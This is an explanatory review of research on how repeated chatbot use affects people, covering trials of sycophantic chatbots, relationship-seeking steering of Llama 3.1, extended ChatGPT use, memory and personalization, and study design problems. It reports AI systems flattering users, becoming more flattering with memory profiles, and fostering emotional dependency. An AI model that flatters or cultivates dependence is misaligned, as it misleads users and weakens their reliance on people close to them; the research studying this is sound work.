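Researchers use the term "interaction harms" for changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that build up through repeated use. For example, a student might talk to a companion chatbot every day for months and gradually come to depend on it for decisions, even though each reply would pass a safety test. The argument for studying these harms separately is that ordinary evaluations score isolated replies, treat all users as alike, and measure what the model writes instead of its effect on the user.

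### Which harms need repeated sessions

The point about measuring the person is the strongest, because no test of the model alone can replace that measurement. The point about isolated replies is weaker, since a well-chosen prompt can reveal a lot. Researchers can detect even a slight bias in hiring advice, which matters only over hundreds of decisions, by comparing the answers to thousands of separate prompts.

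| Possible harm | Simplest test likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model endorses a delusion or a dangerous plan | One prompt that describes it |
| The model slightly favours some job applicants | Thousands of separate prompts |
| The model asks the same needless question eight times | One complete conversation |
| The model flatters people more once it knows them | The same prompt with and without a memory profile |
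| The user comes to rely on the model instead of friends | Repeated surveys of the same people, with a comparison group |

Studies of people can help researchers decide what to put in such prompts, because once a trial has shown that a behaviour harms users, developers can cheaply test new models for it.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest trial of this kind so far in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned a sample of 1,400 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Over three weeks, the chatbot users had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each about situations where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

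All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. Because the model tends to flatter by default, the neutral chatbot also had a second step that removed validating language from each reply. About 84% of chatbot users completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions.

These are the main differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

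| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close friends and family over the chatbot | 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
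| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

An effect of 0.20 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the four primary outcomes showed no significant effect. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so the result would look the same if the neutral chatbot had made people more satisfied.

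The trial is good evidence that flattery affects people, but weaker evidence that the effect takes weeks to develop. The shift in whose advice people preferred appeared early and persisted, so a one-week trial might have found most of it. People's feeling of being understood by the chatbot did grow over time, and it rose faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. In a separate experiment by the same team with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18).

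### Effects that grow with repetition

To show that a harm builds up, a trial has to find a difference between groups that widens over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found some differences of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis, to make the model more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

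The trial had 2,028 UK adults talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics. Some differences between the groups changed considerably, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Difference between groups | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging people found relationship-seeking models than relationship-avoiding ones | 11 | 4 |
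| How much more people relied on the model after personal conversations than political ones | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| How much more comfortable they were disclosing personal information to it | 4.2 | 9.3 |

A single-session study would have overstated the appeal of a warm personality and understated how much people come to rely on personal conversations. This is a problem for developers who train models on ratings of single conversations. People will naturally rely more on a chatbot for personal problems than for politics, but that alone doesn't explain why that difference grew over the weeks.

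Warmth did not improve wellbeing. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics.

Some of the other evidence for slow effects is less convincing. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model. Kirk and colleagues also ran a parallel study in which 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. A month of talking to relationship-seeking models raised people's wish for AI companionship by 5.8 points, while a single conversation had no significant effect. But the daily users had talked to the model much more recently when they answered,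 so a single conversation might have had an effect that faded. People also weren't randomised between the two studies.

They report that 23% of the daily users showed signals of dependency, meaning that they liked the model less over time but became sadder to leave it. If liking and sadness each rose or fell at random, about 25% of people would fit that description. The randomised comparison is more informative. Relationship-seeking models increased the share of such cases by 4.3 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 23 people.

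### Assigned use and chosen use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, which made nine groups. The assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

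People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the amount of use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion study, reports a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in socialising, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation. Chatting may displace time with friends, but a breakup during the month could also make someone see fewer people and chat more. A trial that assigned some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour would better test whether heavier use causes worse outcomes.

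*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice and found that heavier use in the first survey predicted more use for companionship in the second, but not the reverse. This suggests that heavy use comes first, but a lasting problem such as loneliness could still cause both.

Fang and colleagues' null results don't show that voice and topic have no effect. For a standard test with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest effect a trial can reliably find is roughly:

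d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

The trial split 981 people between three modes of conversation, so the number in each group, n, is 327, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect, d, is about 0.22. It could easily have missed effects as small as the ones Ibrahim and colleagues found. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make somewhat smaller effects detectable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. Even split into just two equal groups, a trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 or more.

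Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited for the ChatGPT trial completed it. The nine groups ended up similar in size, so dropout rates were probably similar, but different kinds of people may have left each group. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any earlier change became part of the baseline. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it.

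Phang and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the trial, in which voice users did better than text users after the researchers controlled for time spent. The later finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on, because the assigned mode can change how long people talk. Suppose some people who would have typed for five minutes talk for 20 because the voice is engaging. Voice users who talk for 20 minutes then differ from text users who type for 20, so comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment.

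The two studies together also show that comparing voice with text can mislead when people choose which to use. OpenAI's classifiers detected emotional cues, such as pet names and expressions of affection. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, most of these cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose, voice brought no clear increase, and the text version of ChatGPT produced such cues more often than either voice did. The difference in ordinary traffic probably arose because people who want emotional contact choose voice.

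Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy voice users for three months and fitted a line to each person's daily rate of each cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. Users were selected for being among the 1,000 most active on some day, so part of the decline may be a return to normal after an unusually active day. The logs aren't enough to tell whether the model or something in people's lives caused the increases.

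### Memory across sessions

Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chatbot's history after every conversation. If a chatbot remembers past conversations, its tenth conversation with someone can depend on the previous nine, so researchers can't treat the conversations as independent observations. They have to assign people rather than conversations to each condition, and compare people at the end. Switching someone to another condition halfway through doesn't solve the problem, because the person may already have changed.

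*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested memory directly. For five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from one of three chatbots: one with no memory, one given summaries of their earlier sessions, or one given a profile based on a survey. The study produced 4,960 conversations, but only 992 independent units for comparing the chatbots, one per person. About 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

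People felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more useful and competent as the days passed, at about the same rate whether or not it had memory. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure, but people growing used to the questionnaire could explain some of it. The trial randomised memory, so it is decent evidence that memory made little difference.

Memory did seem to affect what people revealed. The number of personal disclosures in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. Yet people's ratings of their own disclosure did not differ between the groups. The change was visible only in the logs, and researchers needed the survey as well to see that people seemed unaware of it. The disclosure count was an exploratory measure with no correction for multiple tests, so the result should be confirmed in another trial.

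Users of both personalised chatbots were less willing to follow advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that first day, and they acknowledge that its extra instructions about personalising replies may be responsible.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised memory. People noticed it easily, but it had no effect on wellbeing or on how much they liked the model, and made the model seem only slightly more like a friend. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles made some models more flattering, because memory can change a model's replies without noticeably changing the person who reads them. Both trials lasted weeks at most, and neither model had the years of chats and connected email that a deployed system might use.

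### Linking logs to the people who wrote them

Researchers need an identifier to follow a person across sessions, and anonymisation removes it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) used donated ChatGPT histories. The researchers kept no link between donors and data, so they could not delete a history at a donor's request. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), nine people used a companion chatbot and then filled in an anonymous questionnaire, so nobody could match each person's answers to their log. Similar privacy rules limited *Who's in Charge?* to single conversations.

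People can consent to having their conversations linked. European data protection law lets them obtain a copy of their own ChatGPT history. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used copies donated by 80 people to study what ChatGPT keeps in memory about its users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) combined donated histories with a survey of the donors.

Participants drop out with each further request, though. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants had donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers asked those 767 for a second record, of their paid online work, they got 425 usable histories, or 15% of the original group. People willing to share two sets of private records may differ from everyone else.

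Developers can link records more easily. OpenAI matched survey answers to the logs of about 400 ChatGPT users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues. This supports the classifiers used to detect those cues, although only people who chose to answer a pop-up survey took part.

Even without a survey, conversations linked to the same person can show whether that person changes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared the first and last three active months of 530 people whose chats spanned at least a year. This separates changes in people's habits from changes in who uses ChatGPT, but it leaves out everyone who stopped using it within a year.

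Interviews can correct a researcher's reading of a transcript. A user who writes "thanks, that helps" may be satisfied, or may have given up and want to end the conversation. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), 16 students opened their recent chats during sessions of about 90 minutes and discussed how they used the models. *CHOIR* (2025), a study of a chatbot for university research labs, used each person's logs from a month of use as interview prompts, so that people could explain particular choices.

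People may misremember their reasons by the time of an interview. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who sought emotional support from chatbots kept a diary for two weeks, filling it in within a few hours of each conversation. They could attach the transcript, and the researchers later held 24 interviews. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) shortens the delay further by recording users' thoughts alongside their messages, and it labels the reasons behind messages and the reactions to replies. However, asking people for their thoughts may make them more critical of the model than usual.

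### Costs, rare harms and old models

Trials are expensive. Published pay rates and average session times imply that Akbulut and colleagues paid each person who finished roughly $56, or about $11 per conversation, before any recruitment fees. By contrast, Clio analysed existing conversations for a small fraction of a cent each.

Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot pushed one user in 1,000 into a crisis, a trial with 1,000 people using it would have a 37% chance of including no cases. Researchers can't ethically run a trial on the people most at risk, so evidence about severe cases has to come from sources such as the 19 donated logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

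Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Ibrahim and colleagues finished their experiments in April 2026 using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. But they varied flattery, a behaviour newer models can also show, so their results should stay useful longer than a comparison of two ChatGPT voices.

Kirk and colleagues also had a judge score how relationship-seeking 100 models were. On their scale from −1 to 1, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and attachment in the trial was highest at a score of about 0.5. A developer could score a new model on this scale in an afternoon, using only test prompts, and get a rough idea of its effects without waiting a month. This assumes that people respond to a new model's warmth as they did to Llama 3.1's, which researchers would have to check with occasional new trials.
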